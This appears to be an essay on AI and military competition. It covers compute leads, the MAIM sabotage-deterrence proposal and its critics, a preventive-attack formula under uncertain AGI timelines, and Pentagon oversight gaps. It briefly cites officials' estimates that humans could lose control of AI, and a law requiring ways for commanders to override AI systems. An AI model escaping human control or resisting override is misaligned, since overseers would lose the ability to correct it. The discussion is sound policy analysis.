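Money may matter less as AI gets cheaper. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling fast, so many countries could soon afford AI that only the leading country can run today. Reorganising their militaries to use it would then be the main obstacle. The Pentagon has started by placing technical experts in operational units to help them use its generative AI system, ExecutiveGov reports. OpenAI argues that general-purpose technology and economic strength have often mattered more to a country's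 power than particular weapons.

Computing power gives a rough measure of how long a lead might last. Colossus 2's rating is about 190 times the lower-precision score of China's LineShine, but this ratio exaggerates the national gap because the TOP500 omits most AI clusters, including Chinese ones. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI clusters and China about 15%, though its data covered only a small part of the world total.

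On those shares, America had five times China's computing power. If China's computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach the earlier American level in 1.7 years. If better methods raised effective compute 10.7-fold a year, China would reach that level in about eight months. Export controls could lengthen the delay, and stolen models could shorten it.

An eight-month lead in AI is unlikely to be decisive if soldiers have to learn new ways of working. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow fourfold in that time, but the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026, will take a year just to reach initial capability. The lead could be decisive if the advantage came from software that a small team could use at once, or if the leader's AI sped up its own research enough to widen the gap.

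### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take seriously the possibility of a decisive lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a government would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its own survival, whether or not the rival could control it, and would therefore sabotage the rival's project rather than let it succeed.

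If both governments understand this, neither should rush ahead. The three call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments say clearly what would provoke them, and keep large AI data centres away from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people. The rest of their strategy is about keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening domestic industry.

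Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND thought the nuclear analogy was weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first against something that doesn't exist yet, and its target may see that as the start of a war. They also doubted that sabotage could reliably stop work that can move between many computers.

Another difficulty, Jason Ross Arnold argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers, is that spies can count data centres but may miss an improvement in methods that makes a much smaller one sufficient. They might also see danger where there is none. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted much of the logic but thought governments would have to act earlier, because by the time AI was clearly improving itself, there might be too little time left to stop it.

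Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. Large AI projects involve many people, buildings and computers, so a capable intelligence service has several ways to learn about them. A government that is unsure where its rival's limit lies may still choose to stay well short of it.

The reply is convincing about large projects, at least while progress depends on large data centres, but it addresses the objection about durability less well. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, a country that lost half of its supply could regain it in about nine months. Repeated sabotage might cause a longer delay, but each attack would give the target another reason to retaliate. MAIM probably explains why governments might fear a race better than it provides a dependable way to prevent one.

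### How uncertain dates affect stability

Governments may act on their fears long before anyone knows whether AGI is possible or when it will arrive. Mitre told the Senate that beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as the technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses the danger of this period of uncertainty.

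A simple calculation shows how uncertainty can encourage a preventive attack. On average, attacking looks better than waiting if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that a rival will soon gain a decisive lead, r is the share of that chance an attack would remove, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If L is 100, C is 5 and r is one-half, an attack looks worthwhile once p exceeds 10%.

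Suppose two governments both put the median date for AGI 20 years away, and both believe that a rival who got there first would dominate them. One is fairly sure of the date and gives AGI a 2.3% chance of arriving within five years, while the other is less sure and gives it 15.9%. The first government waits, but the second attacks. New evidence could have led the second government to attack merely by making it less certain of the date, even if its median stayed the same.

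The numbers are invented, and real leaders might well reject an attack even if this calculation favoured it. But the formula also shows what could reassure them. Inspections could lower p by showing that a rival is further from success than it seemed. Spreading computers across more sites would lower r, because an attack would achieve less, but it would also make the project harder to inspect, which could raise p.

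Strategic Computing began partly because many Americans in the early 1980s feared falling behind Japan's Fifth Generation programme, which also aimed to build intelligent computers. Roland and Shiman report that America's lead in AI grew over the decade, and that even some supporters of the American programme thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start. Exaggerating the Japanese threat led the American government to fund research, some of it useful. The same mistake could do far more harm if governments responded with sabotage.

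A race can also encourage armed forces to use systems before they understand them. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, described the military's adoption of AI as "a race" in its January strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The department has been slower to put safeguards in place. The Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

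Congress has ordered a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, but the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, two years after the law passed. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 64-fold in those two years. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, which could leave out powerful ones used by small teams.

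Speed and testing don't always conflict. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be treated as the same thing. Soldiers can use a system with more confidence if they know where it fails. Otherwise, they may ignore it or trust it too much.

### Warning, forecasting and what planners have done

Intelligence analysts have long had to advise leaders about events whose timing they couldn't predict. Pease distinguishes warning, which identifies vulnerabilities and things that could happen, from forecasting, which says how likely they are. He considers warning easier, because an analyst can show that an enemy could cross a river without knowing whether it will. A general can use that warning alone to decide to guard the bridge.

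Analysts might warn that AI could give a rival a short but dangerous advantage in cyber operations. That warning would justify repairing weak networks, even if the rival never gained the advantage, but not a preventive attack, which makes sense only if the danger is likely enough to outweigh the harm of attacking. Officials who confuse warnings with predictions may demand a date before taking inexpensive precautions, or treat a frightening possibility as if it were likely.

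Pease thought that analysts could usefully warn about machine consciousness and human-level reasoning but could not forecast them well. Where forecasting fails and the stakes are high, he recommended choosing in advance which developments to watch for. He was confident of a few general predictions, including that AI would bring repeated strategic surprises and that governments would spend mostly after a disruption rather than before it.

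In September 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more, according to a survey reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. Their estimates are better read as a warning than as measured probabilities, since nobody has a track record of forecasting this kind of event.

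Congress has told the Pentagon to do both kinds of work. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) to create a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, and a version became law that December in the annual defence act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the text. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which also includes the deputy heads of the armed services.

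The law requires the committee to analyse where AI is heading over several time periods, including the computing facilities that future systems would need. The committee must also study what adversaries might do with AGI and how to defend against it, and propose ways for commanders to override AI systems. This combination is sensible because a plan for overriding AI systems is useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

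The committee may have trouble doing all this. The law gave it no separate staff or budget, and requires it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so it may have set it up without saying so.

The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027 and will include an unclassified part for the public. The committee expires at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy senior officials will delegate the work to people with less power to change anything. They think pressure from Congress could help, especially in the 11 months after the report. A House amendment proposed in June 2026 would create another Pentagon programme to study and prepare for AGI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).
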